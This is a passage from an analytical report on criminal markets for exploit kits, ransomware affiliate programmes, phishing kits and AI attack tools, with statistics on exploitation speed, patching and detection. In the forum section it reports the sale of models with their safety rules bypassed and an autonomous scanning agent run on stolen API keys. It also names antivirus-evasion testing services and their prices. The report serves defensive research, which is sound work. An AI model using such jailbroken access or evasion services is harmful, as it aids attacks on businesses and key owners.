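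Other forums may work differently, and RuMarket had little trade in zero-days. Allodi never bought anything, so an advert with 300 replies could have led to a hundred sales or none.

### What kit customers did

To study the trade from the victims' side, Grier and colleagues took 77,000 malicious web addresses from Google's list in the spring of 2012, identified the exploit kits they led to, and ran the malware in a sealed environment. They found 32 families of malware, including programs that steal bank passwords and fake antivirus software. Nearly half of the websites that sent visitors into these attacks led to an exploit kit. Blackhole accounted for 29 percent of the domains that delivered the attacks, and the next most popular kit, Incognito, for 13 percent. Burgess repeats a much higher estimate, that 95 percent of all malicious addresses found in late 2011 came from Blackhole. The two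 figures are less than a year apart, so they probably measure different things.

Some kits that anyone could buy seem to have had few customers. Of the domains that led to Incognito, 92 percent delivered the same password-stealing program, SpyEye. Incognito may have had one dominant customer, or several who all chose SpyEye. Blackhole delivered the widest range of malware, as would be expected of a product with many independent buyers. The worked example with 200 buyers therefore fits Blackhole much better than Incognito.

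Customers also needed visitors. A service called SellMeYourTraffic paid website owners between $0.80 and $3 per thousand visits and sent the visitors to Blackhole servers. At Blackhole's infection rate of 9 to 14 percent, the visitors cost about half a cent to three cents per infected machine. Renting a Blackhole server cost $50 an hour or $500 a month, so a customer who rented by the month and infected 10,000 machines would have paid another five cents per machine in rent. The older Phoenix kit still charged a flat fee for a licence limited to one domain. Its price rose from $400 in 2009 to at least $2,200 within about two years.

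### What beginners could not buy

Besides cheap infections, a criminal business needs someone to collect the money, deal with victims and keep everything running. In *Plug and Prey?* (2018), van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues asked how many of these jobs a criminal could outsource. They listed what the main criminal business models need, then looked for it on eight anonymous marketplaces that operated between 2011 and 2017, from Silk Road to AlphaBay. They estimated sales by multiplying the number of buyers' reviews by the price, which undercounts because not every buyer leaves a review.

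Criminals spent about $8 million on goods and services for their own crimes over the whole period. More than 90 percent of that went on "cash-out", mostly stolen card details and other ways of turning stolen data into money. Exploits brought in $17,603 from 115 listings. Their median price was about $5, and the median listing lasted less than two weeks. Six sales of a typical single exploit on RuMarket would have brought in more than all exploit sales on the eight marketplaces combined. Guides that promised to teach people how to make money or run scams earned $2.6 million. The researchers found no listings for three kinds of product, including customer service for victims.

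Van Wegberg and colleagues explain this with an economic theory about when businesses buy something and when they make it themselves. Anonymous marketplaces suit interchangeable goods, such as stolen card numbers, because buyers can switch sellers without losing anything. They do not suit an exploit that needs constant updates, because the buyer depends on one seller for weeks or months. People trade goods like that on smaller, invitation-only forums, or build them themselves.

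The researchers also point to ransomware, which the FBI estimated earned over $1 billion in 2016. The main parts of a ransomware operation appeared to be for sale. If buying them had been enough, newcomers should have rushed in and sales of the parts should have soared. That didn't happen, so the researchers conclude that some part of the work is still hard to outsource. Van Wegberg later said in a TU Delft article, *Cybercriminals don’t simply buy their technology off the shelf*, that the six years of data showed no such rapid growth, although people had compared the trade to a "cybercrime IKEA".

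The study shows that a working attack seldom sells as a one-off purchase between strangers, because buyers need a seller who will still be there next month. It doesn't show that tested attacks are rare. Exploit kits, phishing kits and ransomware-as-a-service are mostly sold through subscriptions or affiliate programmes, and the researchers say that anonymous marketplaces suit these poorly.

### Who vouches for the goods

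Forums need someone to vouch for sellers to avoid becoming lemon markets. On RuMarket, the administrators systematically punished cheats, and most sellers used escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the deal is complete. The forum was also hard to join, so a cheat who lost an account could not easily replace it. Only 18 percent of sellers advertised their first package on the day they registered, and about a third had been members for at least a year.

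The administrators also enforced rules about the goods. They blocked a seller who wanted $3,000 for an exploit for a Windows flaw, because code demonstrating the flaw was already public and a full exploit would soon be freely available.

Anonymous marketplaces relied more on reviews. Burgess also mentions demonstrations, free trials and guarantees, such as a minimum number of infected machines. A good review shows that the product worked for an earlier buyer, but for malware that information may already be out of date.

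Criminals can check for themselves whether antivirus programs miss a file. Ordinary websites that scan a file with dozens of antivirus products share it with security companies, which can then learn to detect it. Underground services run the same kind of test but promise to share nothing. Scan4You, which two men ran from Latvia, offered such tests from at least 2009 until 2016 and had thousands of users. US prosecutors said that one customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from a retailer. In May 2025, police from several countries seized the website of a later service, AVCheck, together with two sites that repacked malware.

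These services made testing routine and cheap, but only for the claim that goes out of date fastest, which is that scanners do not detect the file. A file that passes may still be detected by its behaviour once it is running.

### Shares and rents

Ransomware developers work mostly on commission, so they have less need to prove that their product works. LockBit, for years the largest ransomware programme, let affiliates keep 80 percent of each ransom. RansomHub offered 90 percent when it started in early 2024. Newer programmes set rates by job. Anubis, which the threat-intelligence firm KELA described in February 2025, offered 80 percent to affiliates who encrypted a victim's files, 60 percent to those who used stolen data for extortion, and 50 percent to people who supplied access to a company's network. Some developers also charge an entry fee, which at LockBit was about $777 by early 2025.

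Affiliates also have reason to distrust operators, since whoever collects the ransom can keep it. In March 2024 an affiliate of the ALPHV programme complained that the operators had kept a ransom of about $22 million, and the operators then shut the programme down. LockBit and RansomHub had tried to reassure affiliates by letting them collect the ransom and then pass on the developers' share.

The split between developers and affiliates is a rough guide to which part of the work is scarce. Developers compete for affiliates by offering them 80 or 90 percent of the money, which suggests that people able to break into companies are harder to find than good ransomware. This supports van Wegberg and colleagues' suspicion of a bottleneck, since nobody has fully packaged break-ins for sale. It also suggests that an AI agent that could reliably break into companies would change the business most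 by letting developers keep much of what they now pay affiliates.

Phishing kits require less work from the customer and rent for a flat fee. RaccoonO365, a service that imitated Microsoft login pages until Microsoft seized its websites in September 2025, charged $355 for 30 days and $999 for 90. Tycoon 2FA started at $120 for ten days and $350 for a month, according to Microsoft's 2026 account. Both cost less per month than a Blackhole server did in 2012.

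### AI products on the forums

Security firms have mostly measured the trade in criminal AI tools by counting posts. Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, looked at 4,000 entries from 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five specialised markets. Posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026, Muncaster (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe*. Flashpoint, another security firm, found that criminal discussion of AI rose by 1,500 percent between November and December 2025, according to Channel Insider's *Agentic AI Drives 1,500% Surge in Illicit Activity*. Halcyon counted only 38 posts in December, the month of Flashpoint's surge, so the firms must have been counting different things. Neither figure measures sales.

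*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports much slower growth in a study by Bitsight, which sells security ratings and threat intelligence. Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. AI-related discussion rose by 45 percent, and mentions of AI agents and two related topics rose by 67 percent. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49 percent over the same period, probably in part because gangs had moved to closed channels. Changes in forum discussion are therefore a poor guide to changes in crime, for both AI and ransomware.

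Most of the AI products for sale are not attack agents. Rapid7 (2026) describes a loose mix of Telegram chatbots, prompt collections, stolen accounts and software that puts a new front end on somebody else's model. Halcyon found that most offerings were stolen accounts or models with their safety rules bypassed, and that a stolen ChatGPT account could cost as little as 10 cents. Such products give a criminal a general-purpose model, and nobody has tested them against a defined kind of target.

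One seller claimed that a deepfake tool got past identity checks 92 percent of the time. No outsider has confirmed the figure, but Halcyon's researchers reported that criminals were looking for pirated copies. That is better evidence that the tool works, because people rarely pirate a product they think is useless. Halcyon also described an AI call centre for fraud that works in 25 languages and adds background office noise to the calls.

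Sellers of AI access seem to face weaker checks than sellers on RuMarket did. Sophos describes two sellers who were new to the underground markets but quickly won endorsements from other users. Buyers were asking each other for help with basic setup. A 2026 breach of WormGPT, a chatbot built for criminals, exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users. That is far more than Blackhole's roughly 1,000 customers, though the leak doesn't show how many WormGPT users ever attacked anyone.

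Mentions of branded criminal chatbots like WormGPT fell by 8.7 percent in Bitsight's data, while interest in open-weight models, where no provider can close an account, climbed sharply. One reseller advertised a Chinese open-weight model, GLM, at about 5 cents per million tokens of input, against $1.12 from its developer. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

### Does a seller's dashboard count as a test?

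Of the products in Bitsight's study, MONST3R-AI looks most like a validated attack agent. It autonomously searches a list of targets for weaknesses. A seller advertised it on a restricted forum with a dashboard showing 1,072 findings on 199 machines. The seller doesn't provide an AI model, so customers enter stolen access keys for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and set a spending limit. The keys' owners get the bill. Hinton (2026) reports in *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill* that these losses are common enough that some insurers now limit what they pay for them.

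Bitsight could not verify the 1,072 findings, but its researchers reasonably argued that the tool would be effective even if only a small share were accurate. If one finding in a hundred were a usable way in, the seller would have found ten or eleven at someone else's expense.

A "finding" in a security scan is often only a possible weakness, such as an outdated program or a careless setting, and free scanners also produce long lists of them. A poor tool might report about five findings per machine, as might a good one. The dashboard doesn't show how many break-ins there were, and nobody outside knows who owned the 199 machines or how the seller chose them.

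Blackhole's control panel gave its customers better evidence. It counted the machines on which a customer's malware had been installed, and the customer could compare that count with the number of machines that reported back to them. The panel's success rate also took failures into account.

MONST3R-AI has a further problem that no exploit kit had, because the model that does most of the tool's work isn't part of the package. A seller's results with one company's model are weak evidence of what a customer will get with another's, and the same key may give access to a different model next month. The key may also stop working halfway through an attack if its owner notices the bill.

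Bitsight's findings on MONST3R-AI, a packaged attack tool, do not, as reported, include repeated trials run by a forum administrator, which would be much stronger evidence that it works. Whether anyone has properly tested it is unknown. Customers may not care much, because when stolen keys cover the cost of every failed attempt, they can test the tool themselves on a few hundred targets.

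## Attack statistics: how fast packaged exploits spread

Forum adverts show what sellers offered, but rarely what buyers did next. Security companies record millions of attacks but seldom learn whether the attacker bought the exploit, copied it from a public website or wrote it.

Attack records come from several sources, and each misses something. Antivirus programs report malicious files from customers' computers. These reports, called telemetry, cover millions of machines but hardly any routers or other network equipment, where antivirus programs don't run. Intrusion detection systems raise an alert when a company's network traffic matches a known attack. The attack may have failed, and attacks that nobody has described yet raise no alert. Some researchers put decoy machines online, which catch attackers who scan the whole internet but not those who pick victims by hand. Investigators hired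 after break-ins see the careful attackers, but only at their clients. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business, bases its yearly figures on its own investigations of targeted attacks.

Catalogues of exploited flaws draw on all this evidence. They list each flaw once, whether attackers used it against one ministry or a million home computers, so the number of entries doesn't show how widely the flaws were exploited. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, dates each flaw by when a catalogue first listed it, which may be long after the first attack.

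"Fast" can also mean several things. The number of companies attacked with a given exploit usually follows an S-shaped curve:

N(t) = P / (1 + e^(D − Rt))

Here t is the number of days since disclosure, P is the number of companies attackers eventually reach, R is how quickly the attack spreads, and D sets how late it gets going. Packaging should mostly raise R and P, because all of a seller's customers can begin at once. But most published statistics, including time to exploit, measure when attacks start, and the best measurements of spread are more than ten years old.

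### Older studies: what disclosure did

In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, researchers at the security firm Symantec, studied attacks before and after the flaws they exploited were disclosed. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) explains their method. They looked up which malware Symantec had linked to each known flaw and collected the fingerprints of every file the company's antivirus had detected as that malware. They then searched a separate record of files from 11 million computers for the first appearance of each fingerprint. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, somebody had been using a zero-day.

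They found 18 such flaws, 11 of them not previously known to be zero-days. The attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days, eWeek reported. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew between twofold and 100,000-fold.

The theory of holding an attack back predicts a jump like this. Once a flaw is public, anyone holding an attack gains little by waiting, and everyone else can start building an exploit. But the method probably exaggerates the jump. It can find early attacks only if Symantec later captured the same file, and analysts look much harder for a flaw's malware once they know the flaw exists. The growth also started from very low numbers. Even if the largest increase were overstated a hundred times, it would still be a thousandfold, but a twofold increase could easily be an artefact.

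Bilge and Dumitraș could not tell whether publishing more detail makes things worse, since every flaw in their sample became public. *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2012) compared two ways of disclosing a flaw. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details at once. Under limited disclosure, the finder first tells the software's maker or a coordinating body, so that a fix can be ready. The data were intrusion alerts from several hundred companies that a US security provider monitored in 2006 and 2007.

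Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster. The later version of the study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), also found that attacks reached a larger share of the companies, although the total number of attacks stayed about the same. Full disclosure therefore raised both R and P in the curve. Attackers seem to have attacked sooner and spread their effort over more victims. The effect was stronger when many flaws were public at the same time, perhaps because attackers take advantage of periods when defenders are busy. If that still holds, conditions in 2026 should favor attackers.

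Mitra and Ransbotham couldn't assign flaws to the two groups at random. A finder may choose full disclosure because the software's maker has ignored a serious flaw, and such a flaw would attract attackers anyway. Full details also help security companies write detection rules sooner, so some of the extra early attacks may be ones that sensors would otherwise have missed.

### What public exploit code does

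Publishing working exploit code helps attackers more than publishing a description of the flaw, because it saves them the work of writing the exploit. In 2020 Allen Householder and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University checked every flaw in the public catalogue against two standard collections of exploit code and found that only about 4 percent had public code within a year. The study did not measure whether attacks followed.

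VulnCheck (2026), a company that sells data on exploited flaws, found more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the flaws numbered in 2025, roughly a fifth of that year's total. VulnCheck searches more widely than Householder's team did, so the two figures don't show a fivefold rise. Much of the new code is also worthless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck's researchers review code that people post online to prove that a flaw is real. Fake AI-written exploits have become common for well-known flaws, but the researchers most often reject a posting because it contains no exploit at all.

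VulnCheck's figures give a rough upper limit on how often flaws with public exploit code are attacked. About 420 of the flaws numbered in 2025 had known attacks by the end of that year. If all of them had public code, about 4 percent of the flaws with public code were attacked. That would be more than four times the average for all flaws, though the real gap may be smaller.

When attackers use public exploit code, they use it quickly. The security firm CrowdStrike found that 88 percent of attacks on flaws with public exploit code began within 48 hours of the code's release, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). This figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't mean that a newly published exploit has an 88 percent chance of leading to an attack. It suggests that defenders have about two days to protect themselves against the few flaws that attackers exploit.

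### Attacks that come before the patch

Google's researchers put the average time to exploit at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative average means zero-days in the sample outweigh n-days.

A few long-running attacks can make the average time from patch to exploit negative. If attackers exploit nine flaws 12 days after the patch and a tenth 180 days before it, the average is about −7 days, although defenders had almost two weeks to install nine of the ten patches. The median, 12 days, would describe the usual case much better. As early as 2012, the 18 attacks in Bilge and Dumitraș's study would have averaged −312 days.

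Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the average to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a patch is out. This is probably right for the flaws Google tracks, since about three-quarters of the exploited flaws it recorded in 2025 were zero-days. But Google concentrates on serious attacks, and VulnCheck's list for 2025 is about seven times as long. Attackers had used only 29 percent of the flaws on VulnCheck's list by the day each flaw was published.

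*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median for this longer list was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. Rapid7, another security firm, reported an average of three days for the third quarter of 2026, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). But Rapid7 counted only 43 flaws, all newly exploited and severe, and attackers could exploit 34 of them without a password or any action by the victim. VulnCheck includes flaws of any age and severity, so an attack in 2026 on a flaw from 2020 adds a six-year delay to its figures. A list limited to new flaws would leave that attack out.

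The full spread of delays in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows what moved the median:

| First known attack, relative to publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years after | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years after | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
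| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| All newly exploited flaws | 884 | 495 |

The share of exploited flaws that were attacked within a month of publication hardly changed, from 38 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. The median fell mainly because attackers used fewer flaws that were more than two years old and more that were between one month and one year old. The change would have made almost no difference to an administrator who installs every patch within a month.

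The median also falls when more flaws are published, even if attackers get no faster. Suppose half the flaws that attackers eventually use are attacked within a month of publication and the other half after two years. If the number of published flaws doubles, quick attacks double at once, while slow attacks still come from the smaller number published two years earlier. Quick attacks then make up two-thirds of the total. This probably explains some of the fall from 120 to 80 days.

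### Twice as many flaws, and the same 1.4 percent

Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. That afternoon, VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws and listed 1,363 of them, about 1.4 percent, as exploited. Its figure for the first half of the year was also 1.4 percent.

The share of flaws that attackers use could hold steady while attacks got faster, because time to exploit is measured only for the flaws they use.

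The share has been steady only within 2026, however. Garrity reports 2.7 percent for the second half of 2023, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) reports 1.9 percent for the first half of 2025. The share fell because the number of published flaws grew faster than the number of exploited ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10 percent from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose 45 percent.

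A constant share of a growing total also means more attacks. VulnCheck listed 884 newly exploited flaws in all of 2025, and the 1,363 by mid-November 2026 is already 54 percent more. Most of these seem to have arrived after June, with 495 in the first half of the year, or about 83 a month, and 868 in the next four and a half months, or more than 190 a month. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues including VulnCheck's, had only 674 for the first eight months. Either exploitation rose steeply in the autumn, or the November total uses different counting rules from the earlier ones. Forecasters should find out which before treating 1.4 percent as a constant.

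The percentage doesn't measure the share of flaws that attackers ever exploit, because the numerator includes old flaws first exploited this year and the denominator includes new flaws that attackers may not exploit until later years. Fewer than half of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 had 2025 CVE numbers.

The denominator, the count of published flaws, also depends on who can number them. Epoch AI (2026) points out that Linux developers gained the right to number their own flaws in February 2024 and then numbered thousands of routine bug fixes. For a similar reason, Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. More organisations can now issue numbers, which adds to published flaws without adding attacks.

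Changes in numbering can't explain most of the growth in 2026. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to people searching for flaws with AI. Many of these searches are defensive, and criminals aren't necessarily interested in a flaw that a researcher reports. The work-averse model predicts that attackers will have little interest in a second flaw in a program they can already break into. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI and could confirm attacks on only 14, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general. Attackers may still exploit some of the others, since most had been public for only a few months.

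### Google's count of serious attacks

Totals like these can hide a change in the most harmful attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) tracks a much smaller set of exploited flaws. It counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Over the same eight months, the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 to 10,740.

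Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026, while zero-days rose only from eight a month to 11. By subtraction, n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to about seven, which accounts for more than half of the increase. Zero-days jumped to 22 in August, but one month is not enough to establish a trend. The yearly number of zero-days had been fairly stable before 2026, at 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*).

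Garrity found no such rise. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same number as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. The most likely reason for the difference is that VulnCheck's list includes many flaws in minor software. A third of its new entries were flaws in website content management systems, many of them in WordPress add-ons. Google's researchers look mainly at software that companies and governments depend on. Rapid7 (2026), which counts only severe flaws, also found a sharp rise, from 71 newly disclosed flaws with confirmed attacks in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Attackers may well have become faster at exploiting valuable flaws while the total number of quick attacks stayed flat.

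In one of Google's cases, an AI research agent made by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust, software that lets technicians control computers remotely. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more were by the seventh day. That is far faster than exploits usually reached the kits on RuMarket. The timing doesn't show whether the groups shared one tool or each studied the same announcement. Google called the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator but did not call it a trend.

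### Packaging, AI or better detection?

AI can't have caused most of the long fall in time to exploit. Google's average fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop had happened by 2024, when AI agents were still poor at attacking computers. Kutscher, whose report covers Mandiant's 2025 investigations, doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches came directly from AI.

AI is a more plausible cause of the rise in n-days in 2026. A patch shows where the flaw was, and language models are good at comparing two versions of a program. Google's researchers say attackers may now find this easier than looking for new zero-days. Google Cloud reports that attackers use language models to develop exploits and that sellers advertise tools for doing so. But there is still little direct evidence. Rapid7 found AI in an operational role in 8 percent of the threat reports it tracked for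 the third quarter of 2026, and in the documented cases people still chose the targets. Attackers don't announce their methods, so 8 percent may be too low, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for AI to explain most of the rise.

Better detection also shortens the measured time to exploit. OpenEMR, free software for medical records, is a clear recent example. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR flaws on November 8, 2026, put vulnerable decoy copies online, and saw the first attacks the next day. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, none of which were listed in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Without the decoys, the record might have shown these flaws as exploited months later, or never. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses,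 which suggests a few people with automated tools rather than many separate attackers.

Software makers also affect the figures. VulnCheck (2026) suggests that operating systems rank high among quickly exploited products because companies such as Microsoft and Apple often announce an attack together with the patch. A company that starts doing this adds zero-days to the record without any change in what attackers do. Suppose, using invented delays, that attackers always exploited n-days 80 days after the patch and zero-days 40 days before it. Raising the share of zero-days in the record from 14 percent to 72 percent would then take the average from 63 days to −6. Attackers have almost certainly become faster with n-days too, but the actual fall from 63 days to −7 does not measure how much they sped up.

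Packaging is the hardest of the three to measure, because a packaged exploit does most of its damage after the first attack. The most exploited flaws of 2025 show this later stage. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and three more used it afterwards. Several groups exploited a flaw in SAP's business software before its patch, and suspected Chinese espionage groups followed. These cases repeat the pattern Bilge and Dumitraș found, but the number of groups doesn't show who supplied the code.

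Some fast attacks clearly didn't depend on openly sold tools. VulnCheck (2026) found that 56.4 percent of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 first came to light through zero-day attacks, and that about a third of the ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The gangs must have written their exploits for that third or obtained them privately.

The best statistical evidence that trade speeds up attacks concerns a later step, the handover of access. In some break-ins, one group gets into a network and passes the access to another, which then steals data or installs ransomware. Mandiant saw this in 9 percent of its investigations in 2025, up from 4 percent in 2022. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection.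 This requires an agreement made in advance but not a faster exploit. Defenders have almost no time to act on the first alert before the second group can start work.

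## Defence statistics: how fast patches, detection and takedowns respond

Nobody can act on an alert in 22 seconds, so most defence against traded attacks has to come well before or well after a break-in. Defenders install fixes, write rules that recognise a kit, warn people away from fake pages, and arrest sellers or seize their websites. Browser warnings begin to protect people within an hour or two of a phishing page's discovery, while fixes can take more than a year.

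### Patching exploited flaws

The worked example with 200 buyers generously allowed 30 days for a fix to reach every machine. Verizon's yearly study of break-ins, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, includes figures on the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Organisations have good reason to fix these flaws first, because attackers have already used them. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

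Qualys, which sells software for finding and patching flaws, supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. Abbasi (2026) reports further results from these records in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, on the Qualys blog. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as a separate instance and measures time from the day the flaw enters the catalogue.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogued flaws in the median organisation | 11 | 16 |
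| Share of flaws that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to fix a flaw completely | 32 days | 43 days |
| Instances still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% |
| Instances fixed before listing | 16.6% | 12.1% |

Abbasi also reports a median of nine days from detection to fix, unchanged from earlier years. Verizon's figure is 43 days, probably because it measures the time until an organisation has fixed its last affected machine. If fixes reach machines at random, half of them within nine days, an organisation with one affected machine would typically finish in nine days and one with 20 would need about 44, even though both fix each machine at the same speed.

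About 9 percent of instances, or 47 million, had no prospect of being fixed under current practice. If each affected machine had a 9 percent chance of never being fixed, an organisation with 14 of them would fix them all about 27 percent of the time, close to Verizon's 26 percent. This is only a rough check, because neglected machines probably cluster in the same few networks.

Organisations fixed more flaws in 2025 than in 2024 but still fell behind. By Abbasi's figures, they fixed roughly 59 percent more flaw instances within four weeks of listing, but the total number of instances rose 78 percent. That total may partly reflect how many machines Qualys scanned. Verizon's count of flaws per organisation, which is less affected by this problem, rose by nearly half.

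Verizon suggested that the records might show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process in which people assess, schedule and approve each fix. But the same curve had improved in both 2023 and 2024, which a fixed limit wouldn't allow. Abbasi (2026), in *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, also found that 15 percent of organisations had already patched a flaw by the time it entered the catalogue. The limit probably describes how most organisations work now. Abbasi recommends automated patching, which Qualys sells.

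Abbasi counts manual patching as too slow in 88 percent of cases among the most critical flaws. Attackers were already using half of those flaws before a patch existed. If all of these count towards the 88 percent, manual patching was also too slow in about three-quarters of the cases where a patch came first.

In the 200-buyer example, these figures mean that a popular product keeps working long after its discovery because some machines stay unfixed, and sellers of old exploits depend on those machines. Suppose the buyers keep attacking machines that were vulnerable at the start, 200 a day. On day 28, about 70 of the attacks would still hit an unfixed machine, and the number would eventually level off at about 18 a day for as long as the attacks continued.

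### Patching everything else

Organisations fix flaws much more slowly when nobody has told them the flaws are under attack. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* (2019) followed 3 billion findings at more than 500 organisations. It reports that half of all flaws took at least 90 days to fix and that 18 percent were still open after a year. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* uses the same data and reports a half-life of 159 days, which is the time organisations needed to fix half of the flaws open on a given day. The 159-day figure fits the 18 percent better, because if organisations fixed flaws at a steady rate, it would leave about 20 percent open after a year, while a half-life of 90 days would leave only 6 percent.

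Patching times vary widely around the average, by both vendor and industry. In Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, organisations typically took 15 times longer to fix half the flaws in products from Oracle, HP and IBM than in Microsoft's. Healthcare institutions took five times longer than the fastest industries.

The typical organisation in that study could fix only about one in ten of its flaws, whatever its size. That would be enough to cover the one or two percent that attackers use, if it knew which those were. In the 2019 study, organisations fixed about 70 percent of their high-risk flaws, but only 16 percent of their fixes were for high-risk flaws. Those that chose what to fix based on which exploits were in circulation closed their high-risk flaws nearly twice as fast as the rest. Much of that information comes from captured attacks, so when an exploit is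 widely sold, even organisations never attacked with it can learn which flaw to fix.

### AI-found flaws waiting for a fix

Finding a software flaw used to cost about as much as fixing it, because both needed the same scarce experts. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that AI has upset this balance. Its example is the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for autonomous systems that find and repair flaws. Seven systems searched more than 54 million lines of code, at an average cost of about $152 per completed task. Besides the flaws that the organisers had planted, they found 18 real ones, and 11 of the 18 received patches.

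The contest's 61 percent patch rate compares well with the 14 percent in the Anthropic count mentioned earlier, where 75 of 530 reported flaws had patches. But a contest patch leaves out most of the work of releasing a fix. Engineers still have to check that the patch fixes the flaw without breaking anything else, agree with the finder on when to announce the flaw, and schedule a release.

An unpatched flaw known only to its finder and the maintainer is much less dangerous than one on a public list. But attackers' models will tend to find the same flaws, so each month a flaw waits for a patch becomes riskier as those models improve.

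Clearing the backlog also gives the organisations that use the software more patches to deal with, and each patch shows attackers where the flaw was. If maintainers released the 455 missing patches tomorrow, attackers could study all of them while organisations worked through them. Most of these flaws would never interest a criminal, but someone would have to work out which ones might.

### Recognising a kit under its wrapping

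A patch closes one flaw, while a detection rule can stop a whole product if it matches something the seller doesn't change. In *Kizzle*, Stock, Livshits and Zorn looked for such features in Angler, Sweet Orange, Nuclear and RIG, the most common exploit kits in their data for August 2014.

The code that these kits send to a victim's browser comes inside a scrambled wrapper, which unpacks itself when the page loads. In the three months that the researchers followed Nuclear, its author changed the wrapper 13 times, nearly always with a tiny edit. The author changed the code inside only twice, once to add a check for antivirus software and once to add a new exploit, and removed none of it.

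This pattern arises because a kit author can alter and retest the wrapper within minutes, while any change to the code inside means retesting it on many combinations of browser and plugin. Kit authors had often copied that code from a rival, which made it even harder to change safely.

Kizzle is a system that writes detection rules for attack kits. Each day it processed 80,000 to 500,000 suspicious pages that Internet Explorer users had visited. It grouped pages whose code had the same structure, ignoring the names and random text that differ between copies. It then unpacked one page from each group and compared the contents with known kits, using an existing method for detecting plagiarism. When the contents matched, Kizzle wrote a rule based on the outer code that the pages in that group had in common. This took about 90 minutes a day on 50 machines.

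Over the month, a widely used commercial antivirus product missed 5,916 of 58,856 kit pages, or 10 percent, while Kizzle missed 349. (The paper's printed total for the antivirus product is higher because it counts Nuclear's misses twice.) Kizzle did worse than the antivirus product on RIG, missing 144 of 1,409 pages compared with 30. RIG was rare in the data, and its short code changed more from day to day.

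Most of the antivirus product's misses involved Angler. On August 13 the kit's author changed the one feature the product's rule looked for, and the product missed new variants for about six days. The repacking example used a two-day response. If defenders need six days and sellers change the wrapper once a week, as Nuclear's author did on average, detection works about one day in seven.

The comparison slightly overstates how well both tools perform. The researchers mostly counted pages that at least one of the two had caught, so a page that got past both could go unnoticed. They also ran Kizzle on recorded pages, and no kit author was trying to evade it. They acknowledge that a kit author could keep changing a wrapper until it got past Kizzle. An analyst must also give Kizzle an example of each kit, so it cannot recognise an entirely new one.

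Still, the method shows why defenders can keep recognizing attacks made with a shared product. Blackhole's customers all sent out pages built from the same code, so one captured page could help identify the others. Kit authors also copied each other. In the summer of 2014, Nuclear's author added a check for antivirus software that used the same code RIG had carried since May, so a rule based on that code would have covered both competing kits.

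Defenders can learn about attacks they haven't seen yet from a captured kit. A kit usually serves each visitor one exploit, chosen for their browser, but may hold up to a dozen. *PExy* (2014) argues that security companies miss an opportunity by stopping at that one, since they could use each further exploit to write another rule.

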